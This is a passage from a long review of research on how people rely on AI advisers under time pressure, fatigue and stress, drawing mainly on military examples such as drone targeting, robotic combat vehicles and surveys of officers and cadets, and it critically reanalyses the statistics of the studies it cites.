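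*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) found that people used an AI adviser's advice less accurately with the shorter deadline of 12 seconds. In particular, they caught fewer of the adviser's errors. They also reported a heavier workload. A more transparent display made people more accurate, and they trusted the adviser more and found it easier to use. But the display did not reduce the harm from the shorter deadline.

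That last result is easy to misread as "transparency fails under time pressure". Some invented accuracy figures show the difference.

| | 25 seconds | 12 seconds | Loss from hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic display | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| Transparent display, no protection | 86% | 78% | 8 points |
| Transparent display, with protection | 86% | 84% | 2 points |

Tatasciore and Loft's finding resembles the second row. Time pressure lowers the operator's performance as much with the transparent display as without it, but she starts from a higher level with the display, so she may still be better off using it. She can't expect it to make her perform as well in 12 seconds as in 25.

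Researchers need roughly four times as much data to detect a change in a display's benefit as to detect an average benefit of the same size. An experiment can therefore find that transparency helps overall but miss a modest change in how much it helps under time pressure.

*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), from the same university, suggests that people must be able to keep their attention on what matters to use the extra information in such displays well, so some may benefit more than others. Stress can weaken that ability, so a frightened soldier might benefit less even with a generous deadline. However, this is an inference from differences between people, and testing it would require putting the same people under stress.

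Higher stakes can have the opposite effect from time pressure. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, people doing a similar task could check the advice with a calculator, but they lost money each time they used it. When more money was at stake, they checked more often and were more likely to reject wrong advice. A more transparent display made them check less and removed the extra time they otherwise spent on high-risk decisions, but it didn't make their decisions more accurate. If the drone operator had a second camera, she might stop looking at it once she had a display like that. This would save her a few seconds, but it would help only if the display was as informative as the camera.

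### How long people spend on an explanation

A 12-second deadline is a problem partly because explanations take time to consider. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) measured how much time. Its 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice from a table of facts about the student, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts had counted for and against it, shown as coloured highlighting in the table, as a bar chart or as text.

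All three formats carried the same information, but the time people took to make their final choice varied greatly between them. Highlighting multiplied the time by 1.9, the bar chart by 3.2 and the text by 4.0. In the researchers' model, the baseline is about four seconds for someone who made their first choice in one second and then found that the AI disagreed.

| Form of explanation | Multiplier | Approximate time for the final choice |
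|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 seconds |
| Highlighting | 1.9 | 8 seconds |
| Bar chart | 3.2 | 13 seconds |
| Text | 4.0 | 16 seconds |

In a 12-second decision, the text and the bar chart would use up all the time before the operator had looked at the truck herself. Highlighting would leave her about four seconds. It also appears on the data she has to look at anyway, which may be why it burdened people so little.

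The multipliers come from people who had no deadline, so they reflect how long people choose to take. People in a hurry would presumably skim, but many of these participants skimmed even without a deadline. The median time for the final choice was 5.9 seconds, and in 45 per cent of cases people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

Spillner and colleagues discovered this partly by accident. They hid an instruction inside one of the explanations, telling participants to pick an obviously wrong option, and 87 per cent of those who saw it didn't follow it. At first the researchers took this as evidence that hardly anyone had done the task seriously. But participants were about as accurate as people in an earlier laboratory session, and on the item with the hidden instruction the AI had agreed with every participant's first choice, so they had no reason to read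 on. Across the experiment, people took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them.

This habit is worrying in a soldier. If the operator mistakes the lorry for a launcher and the agent does too, she is least likely to read the explanation that might reveal the error.

People who took longer to make the final choice weren't more accurate either. Those who chose in under two seconds were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those who took more than 20 seconds. Harder cases probably took longer, so this doesn't show that reading made their answers worse.

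### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Most of the people in these experiments were not experts in the task, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Each expert judged 20 images without AI, then judged the same images at least two weeks later while the screen showed an AI's estimate and pictures of the cells it had detected. For half the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown.

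The researchers measured how far each expert moved towards the AI's answer. If an expert's first answer was 20 per cent, the AI's was 40 and the expert's final answer was 30, the weight on the AI's advice was 0.5. A weight of 0 meant the expert ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 meant the expert adopted it. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = .017).

Without the AI, the experts' average error rose from 13.6 percentage points to 15.3 under the countdown. With the AI, it was 11.7 without the countdown and 12.2 with it. Experts whose judgement has become less reliable have good reason to give more weight to a second opinion, so a small shift towards the AI is about what calibrated trust would produce.

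Rosbach and colleagues counted how often wrong AI advice led experts to abandon a correct estimate, meaning one on the correct side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. This happened in 19 of 280 cases (7 per cent) with the countdown and in the same number without it. The experts' average error in those cases was larger with the countdown, 27.8 points against 19.4, and the researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But errors varied so widely that, with only 19 cases per condition, the difference could be due to chance.

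The weights may partly reflect ordinary inconsistency between the two rounds, since experts are unlikely to remember 20 estimates for two weeks, and hurrying would increase that inconsistency. The weights also ignore the direction of a change. An expert who went from 20 per cent down to 10 after the AI had said 40 would get a weight of 0.25, although she had moved away from the advice. A separate calculation that accounted for direction was consistent with the main result, with the AI's influence rising from 0.41 to 0.48 and that of the expert's own first estimate falling from 0.57 to 0.50.

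More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Participants who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so if an officer asks a hurried analyst "are you sure?", the answer may mainly reflect how much the analyst relied on the AI.

### The claim that a deadline triples surrender to AI

*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (2026), an opinion article by Gupta, reports that a 30-second time limit "roughly tripled the odds" that people would surrender to a faulty AI instead of overriding it. Gupta argues from this finding that a human who merely signs off on a machine's output in war has no real control.

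The figure comes from Shaw and Nave (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania, who gave people seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could ask a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o about each puzzle. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short, confident explanation.

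In the experiment on time pressure, 228 people had 30 seconds per puzzle and 257 had as long as they wanted. They consulted the chatbot about half the time in both groups. These are the shares of its answers that they adopted once they had consulted it:

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Wrong answers followed | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit did not make people follow wrong answers more often. If anything, it made them follow right answers less often, so that under the limit they were no more likely to follow right answers than wrong ones. The difference between the limit's effects on following right and wrong answers could be due to chance (p = .102).

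The tripled odds come from a different analysis, which pooled Shaw and Nave's three experiments and evidently counted cases a little differently. It compared how often people followed a wrong answer from the chatbot with how often they rejected it and solved the puzzle themselves. The published shares imply that, without a time limit, about 76 per cent followed the wrong answer and 18 per cent solved the puzzle themselves, which is odds of roughly 4 to 1. With the limit, the shares were about 80 and 6 per cent, or roughly 13 to 1. The odds tripled mainly because people who rejected the wrong answer often failed to find the right one in time, while the share who followed it rose by only about four points. The estimate is very uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from a 3 per cent rise in the odds to a tenfold one.

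Gupta reports the ratio correctly, but a reader could easily mistakenly conclude that hurried people followed wrong answers three times as often.

Running out of time after rejecting a wrong answer is a bigger problem for the convoy captain than for the drone operator, because the captain still has to find a better route, while the operator only has to reject the answer.

In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice, against 20 per cent in the comparison group, and followed slightly more of the right advice. Those averages imply that d′, the measure of how well people tell good advice from bad, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. That improvement is at least as large as the one from RoboLeader's reasons in the first convoy experiment.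 But the same people received both the rewards and the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Soldiers in combat also usually lack prompt feedback.

### When the advice arrives

Shaw and Nave's participants had to ask for advice, but a weapons display often shows it before the operator has formed a view. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of delaying the advice. Seventeen people in virtual-reality headsets watched the view from a drone flying over poorly visible ground and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target. The aiming mark turned red if an AI classified the object as a target and blue if it classified it as harmless. The AI was fast but less accurate in some blocks, and slow but more accurate in others.

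When the AI was right, people were right 87 per cent of the time with the fast version and 90 per cent with the slow version. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50 per cent with the fast version and 61 per cent with the slow version.

When the fast AI was wrong, people scored 50 per cent, which means they resisted the wrong colour about half the time, with two and a half seconds to respond. Baker and colleagues describe this as "blind compliance", which overstates the effect, because there were only two possible answers and someone who blindly followed wrong advice would never be right. The experiment changed the AI's speed and accuracy together, so it can't isolate the effect of the delay. But people had more reason to trust the slow version, which was more accurate, and they still followed its errors less often. This makes it more plausible that having a moment to look first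 helped them.

The researchers then simulated teams by combining the individual answers. A simulated team of eight was right every time when the slow AI was wrong, but only 74 per cent of the time when the fast AI was wrong, because the same false cue had misled many of its members on the same objects. The researchers did not test real teams, whose members might have done better or worse by talking to each other. Still, a commander who has four operators look at the same labelled image should not count their agreement as four independent checks.

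Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey found a related effect of the timing of advice in a 2022 study that gave people either 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. When an aid gave its advice before the inspection, the shorter limit lowered accuracy about as much with the aid as without it, and people accepted many of the aid's errors. When the advice came after the inspection, the shorter limit lowered accuracy only for people without the aid. Inspecting the image first seems to have given people their own judgement to compare with the advice.

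Swaroop and colleagues (2024) pointed out that whether a faster decision justifies more errors depends on what other tasks are waiting. Following a correct AI recommendation saves time, which is valuable in an emergency room or a cockpit, but when the AI may be wrong, it can be better to slow the person down. Their experiments used logic puzzles and varied both the time pressure and whether people decided before or after seeing the AI's recommendation. Time pressure changed which kind of assistance helped most, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used the assistance differently from those who did not.

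Suppose the drone operator has ten minutes and an endless queue of trucks. If she accepts every label, she needs five seconds per truck and is right 80 per cent of the time. If she checks each one, she needs 15 seconds and is right 87 per cent of the time.

| | Trucks judged | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 120 | 96 | 24 |
| Checks each truck | 40 | 35 | 5 |

She would get the most right answers by never checking. But each wrong answer may mean a strike on a farm lorry or a launcher left to fire, and more right answers elsewhere don't undo that. A commander who sets a quota of targets per hour has in effect chosen the first row, which is what the Israeli officers who described Lavender complained about.

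The same trade-off appears when the task takes minutes. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read documents of mixed quality and write an essay justifying a decision on a civic problem. Each person had access to a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it.

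With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began on their own, but with 30 minutes they wrote worse essays and remembered less of what was in the documents. Participants rated their own critical thinking about the same in all conditions, so they would probably not have noticed the chatbot's negative effects.

A staff officer who has ten minutes to summarise a pile of reports should therefore probably start with the assistant, while one who has an afternoon might do better to read the reports first. The loss of memory could matter later, when somebody has to notice that a new message contradicts one of the reports. None of the essay writers had to do this.

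### Why deadlines sometimes raise reliance and sometimes lower it

Earlier studies also conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Stephen Rice and others in which people relied more on automation under time pressure, and Rieger and Manzey's luggage study as one in which they relied on it less. They also cite two experiments on the related tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. Time pressure strengthened this tendency in an experiment on predicting students' performance but had no effect on it in an experiment on consumer prices.

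Much of the disagreement makes sense if a short deadline pushes people towards the quicker option. Following the agent is usually quicker when its answer is already on the screen. If an operator can read the agent's label in one second but needs eight to study a truck herself, a six-second deadline only gives her time to read the label. With a chatbot, consulting the agent can be slower. If she needs ten seconds to type a question and read the reply, and eight to study the truck, then with nine seconds she has to decide for herself.

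| | Time allowed | How the advice reached people | What less time did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore and Loft | 25 or 12 seconds | Already on the screen | People caught fewer errors |
| Rosbach and colleagues | No limit or 10 seconds | Already on the screen | People gave the AI more weight |
| Shaw and Nave | No limit or 30 seconds | Only if they asked | People followed fewer right answers and about as many wrong ones |

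The pattern is only suggestive, because the three experiments behind it also differ in the task, the people and the accuracy of the agent. The luggage study fits the pattern less well, since reliance apparently fell even though the advice appeared without anyone asking for it. Perhaps 4.5 seconds was long enough to glance at a suitcase but too short to weigh that impression against the aid's advice. A proper test would keep the task the same and vary only the time needed to get the advice and the time needed to check it.

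If the account is right, designers can influence reliance by making checking quicker as well as by providing explanations. A button that brings up an older satellite image of the same spot could help a hurried analyst more than a paragraph about why the system chose that spot.

The consequence of a late answer also matters. Shaw and Nave counted a late answer as wrong, Baker and colleagues counted it as a miss, and none of these experiments counted it as approval. With a missile defence system that fires unless somebody stops it, a late answer is an approval, so the careful checking that protects an operator from over-reliance in a laboratory could produce over-reliance in the field.

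### Simulated decisions to kill

Salatino and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the military task. At Belgium's Royal Military Academy, 36 cadets and officers played drone operators who had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. In the hard scenarios, attacking would put civilians or infrastructure at risk, but allied troops might die if the operator held back. Participants made some decisions with an AI's recommendation and some without.

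Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the clearly justified cases, 2 per cent of the clearly wrong ones and 60 per cent of the hard ones. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the deadline or the AI on these rates. They had expected the short deadline to make people rely more on the AI, but the published analysis covers only how often people attacked, not how often they followed the AI's advice. The attack rate could stay steady despite considerable over-reliance if the advice led people to carry out some attacks and forgo others.

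Participants did feel less responsible when they had the AI and when they had a four-second deadline. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and the deadline lowered the rating from 73 to 71. The researchers argue that the effect of the deadline supports the idea that time pressure leads to over-reliance. But an officer may reasonably feel less responsible for a decision she had only four seconds to make, whether or not she followed the AI. The differences are also small, and all the averages are well towards the "fully responsible" end.

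Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found much stronger deference in a simulation where a robot advised people on whether to kill. Participants briefly saw pictures of targets marked as friend or enemy, then had to classify a target from memory and decide whether to fire a missile at it. The robot then gave random advice, agreeing or disagreeing with their choice, and they could change their minds. According to UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*, people changed their minds about two-thirds of the time when the robot disagreed. Accuracy fell from about 70 per cent for first choices to about 50 per cent for final ones. When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answer and felt more confident in it.

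A robot that looked and behaved like a person was only slightly more persuasive than one that did not, so human likeness explains little of the deference. Participants may have deferred because they doubted their own judgment. They saw each picture only briefly, which gave them reason to think the machine had seen it better, and they never learned whether they had been right, so they couldn't discover that the advice was worthless. Soldiers are often in the same position, although a drone operator who can replay the video has less need to defer.

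Before the simulation, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation left by a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously. That makes the result more relevant to combat than one about used cars. But the experiment compared different robots, so it can't show whether the pictures affected how much people deferred to the robots.

### Lost sleep

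The best-known experiment on sleep loss and decision aids had a more encouraging result than most people would expect. In 2011, Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey had people supervise a simulated technical process with an aid that helped them identify and deal with faults. Each person did this once during the day and once at night, after more than 20 hours awake.

Tired people kept performing well with the aid, and a more automated aid helped them more than a simpler one. They were also less prone to complacency and automation bias at night than they had been during the day, apparently because they knew they were tired and tried to compensate.

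The effort made their performance on a second task worse and put them at greater risk of doing badly when they had to go back to working without the aid. The drone operator's second task might be listening to the radio, where she could hear that the truck belongs to a farm. A tired operator may check the agent more carefully and still miss the information that would have revealed its mistake.

One night without sleep is milder than what soldiers go through. The Israeli soldiers slept less than 13 hours during their 96-hour exercise, and nobody knows whether people can keep up the extra care for that long. Reichenbach and colleagues' aid also helped with a technical process that nobody was trying to sabotage.

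This experiment is a good reason to treat fatigue and time pressure separately. A deadline takes away the time for checking, whereas these tired participants still had that time and chose to use it. Someone who is both tired and hurried has the motive to be careful but not the time, so we can't safely predict their behaviour by adding the two results together.

### What a countdown leaves out

In almost all of these experiments, participants who ran out of time lost a point or a few cents and went on to the next image. The cadets in Brussels knew that no allied troops would die if they held back, and even participants who had just looked at pictures of dead civilians could have left.

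Fear could increase or decrease reliance on the AI. It narrows attention, so a frightened operator might notice little besides the red label. But the tired people in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment became more careful when they felt at a disadvantage, and people checked more when they had more money at stake. A soldier afraid of killing the wrong person might also check more, while one afraid of being killed in the next few seconds might accept any label that lets him fire. An experiment that only shortens a countdown cannot distinguish these cases, because it changes how much time people have but not their reasons for using it.

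Researchers could separate the effects of stress from those of time pressure with existing methods. They could randomly assign people to a stressor (a mock interview or mild electric shocks) or to no stressor, then give half of each group 25 seconds per decision and the other half 12. If the adviser made planned errors and a display showed its reasoning on half of the trials, they could calculate whether stress changes how well people tell good advice from bad or only how willing they are to follow it. The four groups would have to be large, for the same reason that Tatasciore and Loft's question was hard to settle. Even the most stressed participants would be less afraid than a Patriot crew that believes a missile is coming at it.

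## Soldiers in exercises, interviews and surveys

Military exercises come a little closer to combat than laboratory tasks with a countdown, because a robot that fires live rounds can hurt someone and soldiers have to use the real equipment, including its faults. In several exercises, soldiers left an AI agent unused or kept interrupting it. This counts as under-reliance only if the agent would have done the job well.

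### Live fire at Fort Carson

In 2020 a platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado, tried out armed robotic combat vehicles, which the soldiers controlled from inside a modified armoured vehicle. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports how four crews, each with an operator and a gunner, performed. Evaluators gave each crew up to 100 points for each of seven live-fire engagements, and a crew needed 70 to qualify.

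The crews qualified in 23 of the 28 engagements. Two crews qualified in all seven of their engagements and a third in six. The least experienced crew qualified in only three because it was slow to identify and destroy targets.

The same soldiers had a low opinion of the equipment:

| | Operators | Gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the cameras and related systems (0 to 100) | 25.9 | 50.6 |
| Robotic vehicle is trustworthy (1 to 7) | 1.57 | 3.50 |
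| Robotic vehicle's autonomous capability (1 to 7) | 1.43 | 2.00 |

The crews also did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology, even after substantial training. In discussions afterwards, they said they worried about safety and reliability. Brewer and colleagues add that the systems were new to the soldiers and still in development, that the displays had technical faults, and that the equipment may not have shown clearly enough what had gone wrong when it failed. The robots also had a safety speed limit when they drove themselves, so a crew in a hurry had a good reason to drive them by remote control.

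These results don't show that the crews relied on the robots too little. The scores mostly reflect what the crews did by hand, so they don't measure how well the autonomous functions would have done. A crew that takes over from a slow robot with faulty displays may be well calibrated. To test this, the Army would have had to send crews round the same course with the autonomous functions on and then off. With four crews and no control group, nobody can separate the effects of the faults from those of the training.

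The gunners rated the robot's autonomous capability 2 out of 7 and thought its self-driving was a problem, although they had never used it to control the vehicle. Brewer and colleagues suspect that the operators' opinions influenced them. In most laboratory experiments each person forms an opinion of the agent alone, but in a vehicle one sceptical driver may persuade the whole crew. A gunner who adopts the driver's opinion without sharing the driver's experience may keep believing it after engineers have fixed the fault.

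Brewer and colleagues also looked for signs of teamwork in what the crews said to each other. Words such as "look" and "saw" made up about 6 to 8 per cent of the talk in most of the four transcribed runs and about 4 per cent in the run with the lowest score, compared with 2.7 per cent in ordinary language. Measuring teamwork this way would spare soldiers a questionnaire, but four transcripts are far too few to show that it works, and a crew that has trouble finding targets will talk less about seeing them.

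Trust formed more easily in a simulator. *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* (U.S. Army, 2020) reports that crew members and AI agents "demonstrated trust and cohesion" in a study with West Point. A simulated robot's display is faulty only if someone programs it to be, so trust formed in a simulator may not last long once soldiers use the real hardware.

### Interrupting the swarm

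Soldiers in SESU, a DARPA and Army programme, were reluctant to rely on autonomous machines even when the machines worked. The programme used virtual wargames to simulate a company of 200 to 300 soldiers with swarms of highly autonomous drones and ground robots. An expert on the programme told an Army conference that "the humans constantly want to interrupt them", according to Breaking Defense. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* reports that the interruptions slowed the company enough for it to lose to companies with less human involvement.

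A robot that needs approval to fire has to send a picture and wait for somebody to look at it and answer. Suppose 40 drones each ask once every five minutes and the operator needs 15 seconds per request. She would need ten minutes to answer five minutes' worth of requests. If the enemy jams the link, she can't answer at all. The experts at the conference also objected that people who direct every move stop the software from using tactics no person would have thought of, though they conceded that most of its unusual tactics fail.

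The soldiers' interruptions did harm in the simulation, but they might have been sensible in real combat. The software could run a swarm only because the simulated world was much simpler than a real battlefield, where a drone might mistake a farm lorry for a launcher. The expert did not say how many interruptions prevented a mistake and how many only caused delay, and without both numbers we cannot call this under-reliance. Reporters could attend the conference only if they did not name the speakers, so readers cannot tell which speakers had a stake in the technology.

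One scientist from the private sector complained of "an over-emphasis on explainability", because software limited to reasoning people can follow would lose much of its power. Another speaker recalled that when he got a digital calculator in the 1970s, he and his colleagues checked its answers on a slide rule for months before they trusted it. The article concludes that nobody can check AI this way, because it makes too many calculations.

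An operator could check a random sample of an agent's identifications instead of all of them. If she checks 60 and finds no errors, she can be about 95 per cent confident that the agent errs less than 5 per cent of the time in those conditions. Soldiers could do this in training to learn when they could stop interrupting the agent, but they would have to repeat the check when the conditions or the software changed.

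### An AI at the controls of a jet

A pilot whose life depends on how an AI flies is vulnerable in the sense that Lee and See's definition of trust requires. According to DARPA's *ACE*, the agency's Air Combat Evolution programme set out to measure, calibrate, increase and predict trust in this situation, using dogfights as the test. The AI would fly the aircraft while the pilot did work better suited to a person. Thompson (2022) also studied this arrangement in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*.

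Air Force test pilots flew L-29 jet trainers many times for the programme at the University of Iowa. Cockpit sensors recorded their bodily responses, according to I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*. The researchers wanted to know whether pilots would trust the AI or take back the controls, according to the Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*.

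Researchers also tracked where pilots looked. A pilot who trusts the autopilot should spend more time on her other tasks and less on checking how it is flying. Tracking her gaze doesn't interrupt her, but the results are ambiguous, since she may look out of the cockpit either to find the enemy or because a hard turn has frightened her.

Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention properly. Pilots did combat tasks during real air-combat manoeuvres, with and without the system. With it, they performed better, their workload was lower and their trust was higher. The comparison makes this stronger evidence than the Fort Carson trial, although the AI's control was only simulated.

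But a pilot who checks her instruments less often will get more other work done while the autopilot flies correctly, and may not notice in time if it heads for the ground. A fuller test would include planned autopilot errors and measure how many the pilots caught and how quickly.

### Planning aids for staffs

Exercises with AI planning software have so far produced more evidence about speed than about judgement. However, the Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal collected data on trust at an event where engineers connected new sensors, weapons and vehicles to one network. Soldiers then used the equipment, including AI-enabled mission-planning systems, in platoon exercises. Mezzacappa and colleagues report that 23 soldiers answered questionnaires before training, after training and after the exercises.

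This schedule can separate what soldiers learn in a classroom from what they learn in use. If their trust rises in training and collapses in the first exercise, the instructors promised too much. In another event, the laboratory questioned 11 members of a platoon four times about an armed drone. In live-fire trials, it assigned 18 soldiers to three groups, and the drone worked better for some groups than for others. This is close to an experiment, because soldiers with calibrated trust should trust the drone more in the groups where it worked better. In its 2025 account, the laboratory does not report whether they did.

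The Army's Ivy Sting exercises have grown from one networked firing system with one command node to three systems with six nodes, according to *Fighting with Data*, an Army War College monograph (Pfaff, 2026). These figures measure how much equipment the Army has connected, not whether a staff officer would notice a bad recommendation.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that units such as the XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to do with 20 people work that took more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. Twenty people can't check by hand everything that 2,000 used to, so they have to know which of the system's outputs most need checking.

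Pfaff watched the corps experiment with AI targeting for four years. He argues that an agent's record is a poor basis for trusting its plans. If an agent labels a vehicle as a tank, an operator can check the picture. Nobody can check in advance whether a plan will work, and the result may not show whether the plan was good, since the best available plan can fail and a badly reasoned one can succeed by luck.

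Pfaff is right about a single plan. A staff could learn more by replaying many plans in a wargame, but the results would depend on how well the game's designers understood the enemy. Pfaff would rather assess how well the whole arrangement of people, data and software fits the situation. He asks whether it makes the battlefield easier to understand, helps people form plausible explanations and improves their decisions through feedback. These questions are sensible, but his observations can't show that a headquarters that scores well on them will catch more of its software's mistakes.

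### What soldiers ask for

In route reconnaissance, soldiers travel through unfamiliar country looking for enemy forces and roadside bombs. Eighteen active-duty soldiers with experience of these missions said in interviews that they would trust an AI teammate more if it communicated clearly, explained its decisions and gave timely updates. They wanted information that mattered to the mission and would help them when time was short.

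This is a good list of things to test, but it isn't evidence that they work, because people are not always good judges of what helps them. In the first convoy experiment with RoboLeader, the group that caught the most wrong advice gave the agent the lowest ratings for trust and usability.

The interviews formed the basis for a virtual-reality test that simulated a reconnaissance mission. People worked with AI teammates that varied in how much they showed of what they were doing and how fully they explained why. When the AI explained its recommendations, people detected more threats, missed fewer dangers and had a lower workload.

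The lower workload is encouraging, because people often worry that explanations cause overload. Detecting more threats and missing fewer are nearly the same result. Both would also occur if people had become more willing to call something a threat, so we would need to compare their false alarms too.

Another experiment compared ways of delivering the AI's messages. When the AI added speech to its visual updates, people had better situation awareness, finished faster and felt less time pressure, because they could keep their eyes on their surroundings. Engine noise and gunfire could remove some of that advantage. People also coordinated more easily when they could talk to each other, which is a reason not to fill the radio with the AI's explanations.

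### What officers say they would trust

Surveys can reach officers too senior or too busy for a week in the field. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them between 36 and 55 years old. He asked them to imagine a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology against an equally powerful opponent. Each officer read nine scenarios and rated their trust in the AI on a five-point scale. The scenarios varied nine features at random, including the AI's precision, its purpose, how far it acted alone, how many civilians died and who regulated it.

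Average trust, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.59 for the least precise AI to 0.70 for the most precise (about 3.4 to 3.8 on the original scale). Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence (0.68) or protecting forces (0.66) than for strikes. They trusted it more when a person kept some control, and international regulation also raised their trust.

Trust that rises with precision is a good sign, but the survey made calibration easy by telling officers how precise the AI was, which they would have to find out for themselves in combat. The officers also gave their ratings with nothing at stake and no deadline that mattered to them. An officer who says she distrusts AI strikes may still approve one if her headquarters expects 50 targets by noon.

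The sample was also small, with usable answers from nearly 100 officers. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* points out that they don't represent the US military. Lushenko (2024) wrote in *Trust but verify*, a commentary on the survey for the Brookings Institution, that service members question the merits of teaming up with machines. The averages suggest a milder view, since they lie on the trusting side of the scale's midpoint.

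None of the nine features was an explanation, so the survey doesn't show whether officers would give up some precision for an AI that showed its reasoning. It would be useful to ask them.

Younger soldiers seem to hold similarly mixed views. Lushenko and Sparrow's *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024) found that cadets trusted AI in theory but took a conservative view of how the military should use and oversee it. The paper says researchers often assume instead that junior personnel will readily trust AI in future wars.

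### An adviser who was right half the time

Some surveys also record behaviour. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an online task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They practised on five images with feedback, then had 10 or 7 seconds for each of ten more. After answering, they usually received advice from what the survey described as an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

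People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the AI's advice. Those who knew a little tended to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those with the strongest background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overestimate their own knowledge.

If soldiers follow the same curve, a short introductory course could make them worse before they improve. But the survey measured each person only once, so it doesn't show that people move along the curve as they learn. People with the highest AI background scores also didn't necessarily know much about AI. Familiarity with AI and experience of using it made up four-fifths of the score, and only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

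In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| General trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8% | 18% |

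The cadets and civilians reported almost the same trust in AI, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing. The civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' military and AI training is a likely reason for the difference between the groups, but they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The statistical comparison adjusts for practice scores, but a score based on five images is too crude to account fully for the difference in skill. The groups also differed in nationality and sex, and the civilians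 did the task in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

The advice in this survey was right only about half the time, regardless of its label. With two possible answers, that is no better than tossing a coin, so the best policy was to ignore the advice. The cadets came closer to doing so. We can't infer from this how they would treat an agent that is right 95 times in 100, when ignoring its advice would make them miss many correct decisions.

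Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians in their survey rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44 and 45 per cent of trials respectively. They suggest that whatever protected the cadets from over-reliance did not reduce their under-reliance. These figures are probably too high. They appear to be percentages of all the easier trials with an AI adviser, and the AI was right in only about half of those, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice.

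A more likely explanation is that the count includes trials in which a cadet's first answer was right, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept the answer. Kahn and colleagues say they looked at advice that contradicted the first answer, but the 516 trials they count for cadets roughly match the total number of easier trials with AI advice of any kind. If the count does include those trials, the survey is good evidence on over-reliance but provides little evidence on under-reliance.

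Their historical example of under-reliance is also doubtful. They write that Aegis correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner and that the crew of the *Vincennes* rejected its output. According to the official investigation, Aegis had not identified the aircraft at all.

### What training can do that an explanation can't

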